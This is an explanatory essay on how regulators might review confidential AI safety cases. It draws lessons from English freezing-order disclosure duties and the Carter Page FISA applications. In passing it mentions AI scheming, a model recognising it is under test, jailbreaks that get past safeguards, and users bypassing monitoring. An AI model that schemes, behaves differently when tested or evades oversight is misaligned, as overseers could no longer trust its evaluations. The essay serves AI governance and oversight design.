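# What AI developers should disclose, and who may correct the record, when a regulator reviews a confidential safety case

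## How a regulator reviews a confidential safety case

A safety case is a document in which the builder of a system uses evidence to argue, step by step, that the system is safe enough to use for a stated purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Rail operators, petrochemical companies and aircraft makers now write safety cases too. Under the older approach, a company showed that its plant was safe by documenting that it had followed the design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about what might go wrong.

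Researchers developed the proposal to extend safety cases to frontier AI (general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability) in 2024. Clymer and colleagues sorted the kinds of argument that a developer might make, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) drew on that work in *Safety cases for frontier AI* to explain how companies and regulators could use safety cases in their decisions. They proposed that the developer write a safety case before a major decision such as a public release. A regulator could then use it to judge whether the developer has done enough. Much of the content is too sensitive to publish, so the regulator would read it in confidence and hear mainly, perhaps only, from the developer, which wants a favorable judgment.

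A judge is in the same position in an ex parte (without notice) hearing, where only the applicant is heard because the other side does not know of the hearing or cannot attend. English law therefore imposes a duty of full and frank disclosure, which requires the applicant to tell the judge even the facts that hurt its application.

### What a safety case contains

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and they presume that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. In their example, slightly simplified here, a developer wants to offer a new model to anyone with a free online account. The developer's top claim is that this release has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer argues that the model could contribute to such an event only if it had one of a short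 list of dangerous capabilities, and that it has none of them. As evidence, the developer offers a report on its capability tests, including the methods and the test script, and a report from outside red-teamers, people whose job is to attack the model and make it misbehave.

A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of the safety case. For example, the testers may have given the model plain instructions, while a skilled user with better prompts and extra software would get far more out of it. The test results would still be accurate, but they would no longer show that the model lacks the capability. A critic might also describe a route to mass death that needs none of the listed capabilities, which breaks the step from "no listed capability" to "no catastrophe", or produce a transcript in which the model does the dangerous thing. In the illustration, the developer answers the first of these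 defeaters by allowing a margin for one year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and by undertaking to write a new safety case once the model has used up that margin.

The tests alone establish little of the top claim. Nobody can measure a one-in-ten-million annual probability by questioning a model. The figure depends entirely on the reasoning that connects test scores to deaths, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not vouch for their sketch as a sound case. A regulator can check the scores fairly easily, but it is much harder to check whether the developer's list of capabilities was complete and whether the developer drew its red lines in the right place.

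### The steps of a review

In nuclear power, rail and parts of the petrochemical industry, a regulator must approve a safety case before granting a licence. A similar review of an AI system would work roughly as follows.

The developer first chooses which version of the model, which users and what period its safety claim will cover. A regulator would normally set the safety objective, though it might leave even that to the developer. The developer then chooses its argument. It can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm in question, as in the example above, or it can concede that the model is dangerous and argue that safeguards contain it, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified its behaviour. The developer runs the tests or pays others to run them, decides when it has tested enough, selects the results to include, and submits the document. Nuclear regulators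 often comment on early drafts, which catches problems sooner but means that they later judge a document they helped shape.

The regulator has to check whether the top claim follows from the smaller claims beneath it, and whether the evidence supports those smaller claims. It can send the developer questions, demand further records if it has the legal power, and repeat some of the tests if it has access to the model. Buhl and colleagues regard a capable review body as one of the most important conditions for the scheme, but they also expect companies to hold most of the expertise in frontier AI.

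The regulator may then accept the case, reject it, or accept it on conditions, for example that the developer keeps the model on its own servers, monitors how people use it, and returns to the regulator within a year. After approval, a new jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) or a large upgrade can undermine the original argument, and the developer should then revise the case. Buhl and colleagues also suggest checks on the regulator, such as an appeals process or regular audits.

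At the start of a review, all the regulator's material comes from the developer. Asking questions helps, but regulators tend to ask about what the safety case includes. A regulator can easily ask why a reported test had only forty questions, but it won't know to ask about an omitted test unless it suspects that the test exists.

### What stays confidential, and who is absent

Three kinds of material keep a safety case out of public view: trade secrets, dangerous technical detail and security weaknesses. The trade secrets include the model's architecture and training methods. The technical detail can be dangerous because a thorough report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain the model's most useful answers. Security weaknesses are sensitive because a developer's honest explanation of how its safeguards might fail is also a set of instructions for defeating them.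 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, describes many of the key details as confidential, and often rightly so.

These reasons do not all justify excluding the same people, though. Protecting a trade secret justifies keeping a document from a rival, but hardly from an outside evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Weapons-related transcripts should go to very few readers, perhaps not even to most of the regulator's staff. A security weakness needs to stay secret mainly until the developer has fixed it. A developer that marks the whole file confidential excludes more people than any one of these reasons requires.

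A confidential review excludes the public, who are probably the least able of those left out to help on technical points. It also excludes competitors, who know from their own work where safety tests tend to fail. They have a strong motive to point out failures, which is also a reason to treat their claims with care. Outside evaluators, also excluded, may have tested the same model and found something different. Business customers don't see the safety case either. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers do not currently give safety cases to customers who build the models into their own products.

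Some of the developer's own employees may think the case is wrong. Only employees know what the company left out, and they have the most to lose by mentioning it. Former employees of AI companies told British MPs in 2026 that commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

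Buhl and colleagues concede that outsiders will struggle to tell whether a regulator is reviewing safety cases properly. They suggest that the regulator publish its review guidance, explain individual decisions, or submit to audits. These measures would help people judge the regulator, but they would do much less to help the regulator learn what the developer had omitted.

### Two duties, a right, and a chance to be heard

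Discussions of "correcting the record" conflate several arrangements that serve different purposes. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a test of whether it could plan a cyberattack, a result that supports release.

The duty to disclose covers what the developer must tell the regulator before the decision, including facts that weaken its case. For example, the developer must disclose if the model passed a longer version of the same test.

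A developer must correct its own earlier statements if they turn out to be false. For example, if an engineer discovers two months after approval that the scoring script had been marking correct answers as wrong, the developer must correct the results it gave the regulator, even though it hid nothing and reported them honestly.

The developer also has a right to correct the regulator. Suppose the regulator writes in a draft finding that the test covered attacks on power grids, when it covered only office networks. The developer would want to see the draft and point out the mistake before anyone relies on it. This right protects the developer from an unfair finding and often makes the finding more accurate.

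Finally, other people may be able to correct the developer's account. For example, an outside evaluator may have run the same test and seen the model pass, or an employee may know that the team reran the test until the model failed. Either could change the regulator's mind, but neither has read the safety case, so neither knows it needs correcting. An evaluator whose work the case describes has a particularly good claim to see at least that description, and could check it without seeing the rest.

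Even if a law imposed both duties on the developer and granted it the right to answer, the regulator would hear only the developer's account of the facts unless others also had a chance to speak. The right to answer can make this imbalance worse, since it lets the developer speak last as well as first.

Researchers disagree about how to bring in the opposing argument. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a third party might write a "risk case", a document arguing that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have already examined and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That is a fair warning about the format, but it doesn't settle whether someone other than the developer should present the opposing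 argument in another form.

### How a document full of true statements can mislead

A developer can mislead a regulator without lying, by selecting which evidence to include in the safety case. Selection is subtler than lying and harder to forbid, and some arithmetic shows how much it matters.

A regulator that sees only five test results cannot tell how strong the evidence is without knowing how the developer chose them. For example, a model might have a dangerous capability that each of a set of independent tests has an even chance of revealing. If the developer names five tests in advance and runs only those, the model will fail all five about 3 times in 100 (1/2⁵ = 1/32), so five failures are quite good evidence that the capability is absent. If the developer instead runs twenty tests and reports five that the model failed, the report is still true but provides almost no evidence, because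 a model with the capability will fail at least five of the twenty more than 99 times in 100.

The developer may have acted in good faith. Its staff may have thought, perhaps rightly, that the other fifteen tests were badly designed. But that was a judgement, and the regulator had no chance to disagree with it. Martino Lena (2026) makes this complaint about reporting in Europe in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. She argues that developers take positions on what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is the same gap as in the arithmetic, though hers is an opinion piece and gives no example of a regulator that was actually misled.

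Vague terms make a safety case harder to review. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers had to supply their own definition of "severe harm" because Google DeepMind had not defined the harm that its case ruled out. A developer can also technically disclose a bad result by putting it on page 340 of an annex, where a busy official may never notice it.

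A developer can also mislead itself before it misleads the regulator. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", engineers' term for a safety case that only confirms what the company had already decided. They think work on frontier AI runs this risk because it concentrates on release. The developer argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong, and says little about the choices it made while building the model. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for its safety.

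Barrett and colleagues add a newer worry, that AI tools can draft a coherent safety case even when nobody at the company understands the system. A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it had that understanding. A duty to disclose known facts achieves little if nobody looked for the awkward ones, so it probably needs to be paired with a duty of proper inquiry before applying.

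### How far regulators receive safety cases at the end of 2026

Regulators mostly do not review confidential safety cases. The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, in addition to the reporting duties in the AI Act.

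The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The government's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test models, but it does so by voluntary agreement and is not a regulator. The committee observed that such cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or action if the Institute and the company disagree about the model's safety.

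Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* explains that US federal measures are largely voluntary and that the firmer duties come from the states. California, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. But a framework is a company's general plan for managing risk, while a safety case has to show that one particular system is safe enough. Australia announced on 10 November that it would create a frontier AI regulator and make independent evaluation mandatory, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet produced a draft law.

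Developers have begun to write safety cases for their own use. In a September 2026 post quoted in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and said that the same rigour as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard to reach. By November it had introduced them as an internal process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names an advisory group inside the company and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no public authority, as bodies that may review or oversee its safety decisions.

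Confidential review of AI safety cases by a regulator that can refuse approval is still largely a proposal, and its designers have not yet settled what the developer must disclose that weakens its own case. Courts, patent offices and nuclear regulators have had to settle this for their own one-sided proceedings, sometimes after serious failures. Any such proceeding needs rules on what the only party present must disclose, who else may correct its account, and how early a correction must come to make a difference.

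## Freezing orders: the duty of full and frank disclosure

English judges have spent more than a century working out what a party must tell the court when the other side is absent, and much of that work now happens in disputes over freezing orders. A freezing order forbids a defendant to hide or give away assets before the court has decided the claim. Suppose a company sues a former director for £10 million. The trial may be two years away, and by then the director could have moved the money to a relative or a company abroad, so the claimant would win but collect nothing. The order gives the claimant no security over the money, and the defendant can usually still pay ordinary living and business expenses. A worldwide freezing order covers assets in every country.

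In *MEX Group Worldwide Limited v Stewart Owen Ford & Ors*, Males (2024) restated for the Court of Appeal the test a claimant must satisfy. The claimant needs a good arguable case, which is one that is more than barely arguable but may have less than an even chance of success. It also needs solid evidence of a real risk that the defendant will put assets beyond the reach of a judgment, and the order must be just and convenient in all the circumstances.

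Claimants almost always apply for freezing orders without notice, because telling a dishonest defendant would give them time to empty the account. The judge therefore restricts the defendant's use of their own property after hearing only from the claimant. In a later judgment in the same dispute, *Mex Group Worldwide Limited v Stewart Owen Ford & Ors*, Griffiths (2026) quotes an older warning that such orders can ruin a thriving business.

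### What the applicant must tell the judge

The duty of full and frank disclosure is older than the freezing order, which dates from the 1970s. In 1917 the Court of Appeal held that Princess Edmond de Polignac should lose a provisional order stopping the Kensington Income Tax Commissioners from taxing her. Her sworn statement had misled the judges, so the merits of her tax argument did not matter. In *Brink's Mat v Elcombe* (1988), the same court listed the principles and declined to discharge an order over an innocent omission. The law firm Gardner Leader's guide *Without Notice Applications* (2025) still treats *Brink's Mat* as the leading authority.

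Judges now usually start from the thirteen-point summary by Carr (2019) in *Tugushev v Orlov and others*. Under its first point, the applicant must disclose every material fact, meaning whatever the judge needs to know to deal with the application. That includes weaknesses in the legal argument, the applicant's own intentions, and related proceedings in other countries.

The applicant also has a duty of proper inquiry. Before going to court, it must investigate its own claim and any likely defence, and it is responsible for any material facts that reasonable inquiries would have uncovered. Urgency can excuse untidy evidence, but not a failure to identify the main facts on which the claim depends.

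The applicant must also put the other side's case. Because the judge has departed from the ordinary rule of hearing both parties, the applicant must point out the evidence and arguments it can reasonably expect the absent party to raise. In practice, its lawyers have to write the best short version of their opponent's case and read it to the judge.

Fair presentation limits how the applicant may do this. Carr says it is not enough "merely to exhibit numerous documents". In the Mex case the applicant filed a bundle of 1,322 pages for a single hearing, and the first judge to review the order remarked that nobody could have expected his colleague to read it all. A judge can therefore miss a fact even though the applicant has filed the document containing it.

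Judges also consider failures of disclosure in proportion. A defendant in a large commercial dispute can always find something the applicant might have explained better, so the court asks whether the presentation as a whole misled the judge in a material respect.

If the applicant breached this duty, the court's usual starting point is to discharge the order at once, at least where the failure was substantial or deliberate. The court will do this even if the first judge would have made the same order knowing all the facts. Carr calls this approach intentionally penal. If an applicant lost its order only when the hidden fact would have changed the outcome, it could hide every awkward fact at almost no risk. If nobody found out, it would have its order, and if somebody did, it would be no worse off than if it had been honest. Penal discharge makes concealment risky even for an applicant with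 a good case.

Even after a failure to disclose, a judge can keep the order in force, or discharge it and grant a new one, if the interests of justice require it. The judge will consider how important the missing facts were, how far the applicant was to blame, the need to deter others, and the injustice of leaving a defendant free to move assets. Sometimes an order to pay legal costs is a sufficient penalty. But Carr adds that a strong underlying claim never excuses a failure to disclose.

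### Tugushev v Orlov: a disclosed conviction and an unchecked denial

Alexander Tugushev claimed that Vitaly Orlov, his former business partner, had cheated him out of a one-third interest in the Norebo Group, a Russian fishing business with 46 vessels and over 3,000 staff. He valued the claim at $350 million. In July 2018 he obtained a worldwide freezing order without notice, and Orlov later asked Carr to discharge it. Orlov made ten complaints about what Tugushev had told the first judge, only one of which led to discharge.

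The failed complaint concerned Tugushev's fraud conviction. In 2007 a Russian court had convicted him of taking $3.7 million for promising fishing quotas that he had no power to grant. In his sworn statement to the English judge, he disclosed the conviction but said the charge was false and politically motivated. Orlov objected that this hid the strength of the evidence. Several witnesses had testified against Tugushev, and the police had recorded him in a sting operation.

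Carr agreed that it would have been better to mention the recordings. She also rejected Tugushev's argument that a lower standard applied because the conviction affected only his credibility, since the whole case depended on whom the court believed. But she held that he had disclosed enough. An early passage in his statement mentioned little more than the arrest and the sentence, and would not have been enough by itself, but a later passage gave the charge, the sum, the abuse of his official position and the six-year sentence. Any judge would infer that a court does not impose six years without substantial evidence, and Tugushev was free to add that he disputed the verdict.

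The complaint that succeeded concerned one part of Tugushev's claim, that Orlov and others had taken his shares in one of the group's companies. Orlov answered that Tugushev had given up the shares voluntarily in 2003, when he became deputy chairman of Russia's State Fisheries Committee. Tugushev told the first judge about this defence and quoted Orlov's own statement of it, then said it was false in every respect.

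In May 2019, shortly before the hearing to challenge the order, two employees sorting papers for an office move found copies of the file from Tugushev's criminal case. The file contained two official declarations, from 2003 and 2004, in which he stated that he held no shares in any commercial organisation. It also contained a signed letter from 2004 saying that he had taken all necessary steps to dispose of his shareholdings on entering government service. Tugushev accepted that the documents were genuine, but said he had forgotten them and that they did not mean what Orlov thought.

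Carr left the meaning of the documents to be decided at trial. Whatever they meant, they were plainly material, and Tugushev could have disclosed them along with his explanation. She was not willing to find, without a trial, that he had hidden them on purpose, although he had once spent more than four months studying the same criminal file, but she did find that he had been reckless. He knew what Orlov would say, so he had to consider whether it might be true and ask the people who could tell him, including his former lawyers, the civil service and the tax authorities. He appeared to have asked none of them. If he could not remember what he had signed fifteen years earlier, he should have told the judge that instead of issuing a flat denial.

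So Tugushev had met one part of the duty by reporting the absent party's argument, but failed another by not finding out whether the argument was right. A developer could easily do the same by writing in its safety case that critics believe users can bypass its monitoring system, and that they are mistaken, without having had anyone try to bypass it. The regulator would then know about the objection, but would be more confident in the system than the developer's evidence justified.

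Carr discharged the freezing order and then considered whether to grant a new one. She now had Orlov's evidence and found no real risk that he would hide his assets. Most of his wealth was in a fishing group that he had spent his working life building, and his shares were worth about $718 million, roughly twice the claim. She added that after such a failure she would have wanted a clear and compelling case before granting another order.

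She was more lenient over a separate order that let Tugushev serve his claim on Orlov abroad. She set aside the part that the failure affected, granted it again, and made Tugushev pay the related costs. She thought it was fair to penalise him with the loss of a drastic interim remedy, but disproportionate to stop him bringing the claim in England at all. Later cases in other fields also raise the problem of matching the remedy to the failure.

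### Mex Group v Ford: starting again at the return date

A without-notice order lasts only until the return date, a later hearing at which the party absent from the first hearing can contest it. In the Mex case, the Court of Appeal had to decide how much the first hearing counts at the second.

Mex Group, a Hong Kong company, owns the trading business MultiBank. In 2020 it reached a settlement, recorded in a court order in the British Virgin Islands, under which another company paid it about €36 million. Its opponents said the settlement was a sham devised to take money from investors. In October 2023 Mex Group sued twelve defendants in Scotland, alleging that they had conspired to undo the settlement. A Scottish judge made orders in its favour without notice, and two days later Mr Justice Lavender, in London, granted a worldwide freezing order in support of the Scottish claim, also without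 notice.

Three of the defendants challenged the London order. The deputy judge had to decide whether Mex Group had a good arguable case, and he gave some weight, "at the lower end of the scale", to the Scottish judge's view that it did. Males held that this was an error of principle and that the Scottish view deserved no weight. A court hears one side alone only because it has to, and goes no further than necessary. At the return date the claimant must prove every contested requirement afresh, and having persuaded an earlier judge does not help it. Otherwise, an advantage it gained in the defendant's absence would carry over into the hearing meant to let the defendant respond.

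Males treated the Scottish judge's later decisions on the same claim differently, because by then the judge had heard from some of the defendants. The judge had also given written reasons, which Males found cogent and deserving of weight, though not conclusive. The equivalent for a regulator that had heard only from the developer before approving a safety case would be to disregard that approval when an outsider produces evidence against the case, since the approval would add nothing to the developer's evidence.

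Lord Justice Coulson wrote the part of the judgment on disclosure, and the other two judges agreed with him. He found four material failures, which show that a record can go wrong in very different ways.

The most serious omission concerned a judge in the British Virgin Islands who had found a good arguable case that the settlement was a fraud. The regional court of appeal later removed him from the case for apparent bias but, in a separate judgment the same day, upheld his finding. Mex Group's sworn statement to Lavender described the removal and attached that judgment, but did not mention the other one. Its barrister, evidently unaware of the second judgment, then told Lavender that the appeal court had reversed the adverse findings. Coulson inferred that somebody had left the second judgment out deliberately. Mex Group answered that Lavender knew of a freezing order against it in the islands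 and could have worked out the rest. Coulson replied that the applicant must explain such things to the judge and not leave him to draw inferences.

Mex Group had also misled Lavender about timing. It relied on a report by a firm of investigators, and he heard that it had hired them in August 2023, which made the application look prompt. In fact they had been working for at least eighteen months and had delivered five reports containing most of the important information by August 2022. The bundle included earlier versions without their dated cover pages. The delay mattered because a claimant who has known the important facts for over a year without acting will struggle to persuade a judge that the defendant is about to hide his money.

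The third failure was a false statement that two of the defendants were not parties to the litigation in the islands. If Lavender had known that they were, he would have asked why Mex Group had not sought its freezing order there. The fourth was a failure to tell the judge that Mex Group had signed its claims over to another company in its group in 2022, and so may have had no right to sue. Coulson accepted that this was an innocent oversight but held that minimal inquiry would have uncovered the document.

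While the appeal was pending, a search in Scotland produced new documents that helped Mex Group considerably. Males found that, with these documents, it had a good arguable case and there was a risk of dissipation, but this did not save the order. Coulson said that a party who has misled a judge should not be able to keep the order in the hope that better evidence will turn up. This is a clear case of penal discharge, but the court also had a second reason. The three defendants had no connection with England, and the court would have refused the order on that ground alone. Carr, too, had a second reason for refusing Tugushev a new order. The judges in both cases say firmly that non-disclosure would have been enough on its own, but neither case is an example of a claimant losing an order to which it was otherwise entitled.

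The defendants exposed the failures in each case. Orlov had pressed the point about the shares for a year before the file appeared, and the defendants to the Mex claim already knew what the courts in the islands had decided. They knew the facts themselves and had a strong reason to check every line of the claimant's evidence. A return date is useful because it is a hearing that someone with that knowledge and motive attends. Surveillance warrants often have no such hearing, since the target may never learn of them.

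Even when a judge discharges a freezing order at the return date, it can stay in force for months. The deputy judge discharged the order against the three defendants in December 2023 but suspended his decision so that Mex Group could appeal, and the order stayed in force until August 2024. It lasted longer against the other defendants, who had not joined the challenge.

### The cross-undertaking in damages

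A defendant may therefore suffer months of loss under an order that no court should have made. The judge requires the claimant to give a cross-undertaking in damages, a promise to pay for the harm if the court later decides that the defendant deserves compensation. The claimant makes this promise to the court, so breaking it is contempt. Unlike penal discharge, which punishes a claimant for misleading the judge, the undertaking makes the party who asked for a mistaken order bear its cost, even if that party did nothing wrong.

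Griffiths explains that a court enforcing the promise first decides whether to hold an inquiry into the defendant's losses. It normally holds one once the injunction has proved unjustified, unless there are special circumstances such as long delay by the defendant or misconduct in the litigation. The defendant needs only an arguable case that the injunction caused it loss. At the inquiry, the court calculates damages broadly as if the claimant had broken a contract not to interfere with the defendant's business.

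By early August 2024 the lawyers in the Mex case had the Court of Appeal's draft judgment and knew that the freezing order would no longer bind three of the defendants, though it still bound the others. On 7 August, the day before the judgment became public, Mex Group's solicitors notified the Frankfurt and Vienna stock exchanges of the order, which they had not done in the previous nine months. They also told the listing agents and custodians of CSM, a defendant that issued bonds. Frankfurt delisted CSM's bonds, Vienna refused to list any, and the listing agents resigned. Griffiths thought it a reasonable and compelling inference that Mex Group had meant to do as much damage as it could while it could still use the order, and Mex Group's barrister could offer no other explanation.

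In March 2025 Mex Group abandoned the Scottish claim, for what the judge there called "no demonstrably satisfactory reason". Later that year Mr Justice Freedman ordered an inquiry into the losses of CSM and its owner of record, Colm Smith, who says he lost more than €22 million. According to Solicitors Journal's *Mex Group Worldwide Limited v Stewart Owen Ford*, CSM and Smith had both been in contempt for failing to disclose their assets, but Freedman imposed no fine or prison term because the freezing order should never have existed.

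On 17 March 2026 Griffiths ordered a second inquiry for three more defendants. One of them, the firm Regal, earned a 10 per cent fee for introducing investors to CSM's bonds. It says those investments fell from $7.3 million in 2023 to $3.9 million in 2024 and $1.1 million in 2025. Mex Group argued that another, Stewart Ford, did not deserve compensation because Britain's financial regulator had fined him and banned him for life. Griffiths held that only Ford's conduct in the litigation could count against him, because the law's protection is not limited to people of good character.

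More than two years after the original order, no court has assessed damages, and the defendants may still fail to prove their figures. Enforcing the promise also requires an identifiable victim who knows what caused the loss, such as a wrongly frozen company. People harmed by an AI system that a regulator approved on incomplete information might meet neither condition, so a developer's promise to compensate them would be much harder to enforce.

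### What candour does not require

A cross-undertaking is worth only as much as the claimant can pay, so the claimant's finances can be a material fact. That was the issue in *Astor Asset Management 3 Limited & Ors v Ricardo Benjamin Salinas Pliego*, an appeal in which Popplewell (2025) gave the lead judgment.

Ricardo Salinas, a Mexican businessman, had pledged shares worth more than $415 million as security for loans of about $113 million. He alleged that the lenders were fraudsters who had secretly sold the shares, and in August 2024 he obtained freezing orders against them. His evidence described him as one of the richest people in Mexico, worth several billion dollars. The defendants complained that he had failed to disclose a long series of embarrassments, including a settled American securities complaint, fines against his companies, a tax dispute, and the seizure of a golf course.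 His side answered each point and noted that *Forbes* put his family's fortune at $9.9 billion.

The Court of Appeal rejected the complaint. According to Gardner Leader, the judges accepted that doubts about an applicant's honesty or finances can be material, and that the applicant must then summarise those doubts fairly even if it disputes them. It does not have to prove or disprove them at the first hearing. The defendants had shown no real risk that Salinas would be unable to pay. Where there is genuine doubt about an applicant's ability to pay, the judge can still grant the urgent order and require fortification, such as a bank guarantee or a payment into court.

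This rests on the rule against mini-trials. A defendant generally cannot have an order discharged for non-disclosure if the fact the claimant allegedly hid is disputed in the main case. Otherwise the court would have to try the case to decide whether the claimant should have disclosed that fact. The rule did not apply to Tugushev's declarations because he admitted signing them. In the Mex case, the Court of Appeal applied the rule in the claimant's favour. It rejected a criticism of how Mex Group had described the links between several defendants because the parties disputed those links. Coulson also held that an applicant need not anticipate every detailed defence that might emerge later.

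This limit is sensible for a court that will hold a trial, but a regulator may never hold one, and disputed facts, such as whether a model recognised that it was under test, could be among the most important in a safety case. It would be a mistake to apply the same rule and leave a serious disagreement among the developer's own engineers to be settled later. At a minimum, the regulator needs to know that the disagreement exists. English law likewise requires an applicant with a disputed past to disclose that the dispute exists.

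The other limit applies to defendants who allege non-disclosure. In the Mex case, the defendants alleged eighteen failures over 67 paragraphs, then added fourteen more on appeal. Coulson observed that such challenges almost always succeed or fail on a handful of points. Males went further, writing that in future a court should refuse to consider the issue at all if a defendant presents a long list without trying to pick out the important failures.

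Irwin and Tickner, two solicitors who discussed the judgment in the *Law Society Gazette*, think this may be harsh. The deputy judge and the Court of Appeal disagreed about which omissions mattered, so a defendant can hardly be sure in advance. A large number of small omissions may also be significant in itself, and an undeserving applicant could now defend itself by complaining about the length of its opponent's list. Their point about the number of omissions seems the strongest. Twenty minor omissions that all favour the applicant are evidence of how it selected its material, even if no single one would have changed the judge's mind. Requiring the most important points to come first would deal with most of the court's difficulty without discarding that evidence.

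Other legal systems apply different standards. The Scottish judge in the Mex litigation declined to follow Carr's summary, and it appears that in Scotland only a deliberate or reckless failure to disclose counts as a breach. Under that test, Mex Group would probably have gone unpunished for forgetting the transfer of its claims.

### The American rule binds the lawyer

In the United States, the best-known statement of the duty is Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form. It requires a lawyer in an ex parte proceeding to tell the tribunal all material facts the lawyer knows that will help it reach an informed decision, whether or not the facts are adverse.

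The American rule, like the English duty, covers harmful facts, but it places the obligation on the lawyer. The English duty rests on the applicant, who loses the order if it fails to comply, although its lawyers share responsibility for a fair presentation. A lawyer who breaks the American rule faces professional discipline, but the rule itself does not provide for discharge of the order. The person bound by the American rule therefore has a licence and a reputation to protect, and may have less at stake in the result than the client does.

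Rule 3.3(d) is weak because it covers only facts "known" to the lawyer. The Model Rules define this as actual knowledge, although a disciplinary body may infer it from the circumstances. The lawyer need not search for what the client has failed to mention. Tugushev's lawyers did not know about his declarations, and Carr had no doubt that they would have disclosed them if they had. The barrister who told Lavender that an appeal court had reversed the findings against Mex Group believed this was true. Neither Tugushev's lawyers nor the barrister would have broken the rule, but the judge in each case would still have decided on a false account. A safety case written by outside counsel, or by a compliance team that sees only what the engineers send it, would have the same gap unless the duty also bound the company.

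## Surveillance warrants: one-sided review in which the absent party is never heard

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears only from the US government in almost all its cases. Congress created it in 1978, in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), after a Senate committee found that officials had long spied on Americans for their political views without warrants. If the FBI wants to tap the phone of an American it suspects of working for a foreign state, the Justice Department must apply to one of the court's judges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the phone or account in question. An order against a US person (broadly, a citizen or permanent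 resident) lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

An ordinary criminal wiretap also begins with a one-sided application, but a defendant may be able to challenge it later in court. FISA targets rarely get that chance, and most never learn that the order existed, so there is usually no later hearing where the government's omissions could come out. Appeals don't solve this problem, because Congress set up the higher court to review refusals, and when a judge grants an order, the government is the only party present and has no reason to appeal.

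### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page was an energy consultant who advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy, and the FBI suspected him of acting for Russia. A judge approved surveillance of him in October 2016. Three other judges renewed the order in January, April and June 2017, so the surveillance lasted almost a year. Page learned of it from newspaper reports, and the applications became a political controversy. Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general (its internal watchdog), investigated the applications. His staff examined over a million documents and interviewed more than a hundred witnesses.

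The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) counted at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to surveil Carter Page, seven of them in the first. The FBI cited Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as grounds for suspicion but left out an innocent explanation. Two months before the first application, another American agency had told the FBI that Page was its approved "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013 and had reported to it on his dealings with such officers, including one mentioned in the application. When the Justice Department lawyer drafting the application asked about any such relationship, the FBI case agent wrongly replied that it was too old to matter.

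The FBI also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents had funded. The application described his earlier work for the FBI as corroborated and used in criminal proceedings, which made him sound more reliable than his record justified. FBI policy required the agent who handled Steele to approve that description, but nobody showed it to him, and he later told the inspector general's staff that he would have refused. Steele also alleged that Page was conspiring with Paul Manafort, the campaign chairman. Page had told an FBI informant, who was secretly recording him, that he had never met or spoken to Manafort, but the FBI did not tell the judge about this denial.

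FBI policy required agents to recheck every factual statement they carried over into a renewal application, but the earlier errors stayed in and the agents added new ones. Soon after the first renewal, the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted Steele's reports on several critical issues. The FBI still relied on those reports in the next two applications, and told the court that it had spoken to the source and found him truthful and cooperative. This accurately described the FBI's opinion of the source, but any judge would have taken it as support for Steele.

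Before the last renewal, the agent who would swear to the facts asked whether Page had ever been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, obtained the answer by email, then altered the email to say that Page was "not a source" before passing it on. The agent relied on it and signed. Clinesmith later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Unlike Tugushev in his freezing-order application, the agent had made a proper inquiry on this point, but a colleague gave him a false answer.

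Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that the case agents had misled the court on purpose, but he also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. He declined to guess whether the judges would have refused the orders if they had known everything. The Justice Department later conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two applications.

### What the court said about candour

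The presiding judge, Rosemary Collyer, responded in an order of 17 December 2019 that the government owes the court a heightened duty of candour because it faces no opponent there, and that the FBI's conduct was "antithetical" to that duty. She added that FBI staff had made unsupported claims and withheld contrary information about Page so often that the court could not be sure the FBI's other applications were reliable.

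Collyer demanded a sworn account of how the government would fix the problem. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Appointing An Amicus Curiae* (2020) records that she wanted to know how each application would accurately and completely reflect material "information possessed by the FBI". This standard is higher than the American rule on lawyers' candour because it covers facts in any FBI file, including those the person drafting the application has never seen. But it is narrower than the English duty of proper inquiry because it covers only what the FBI already has.

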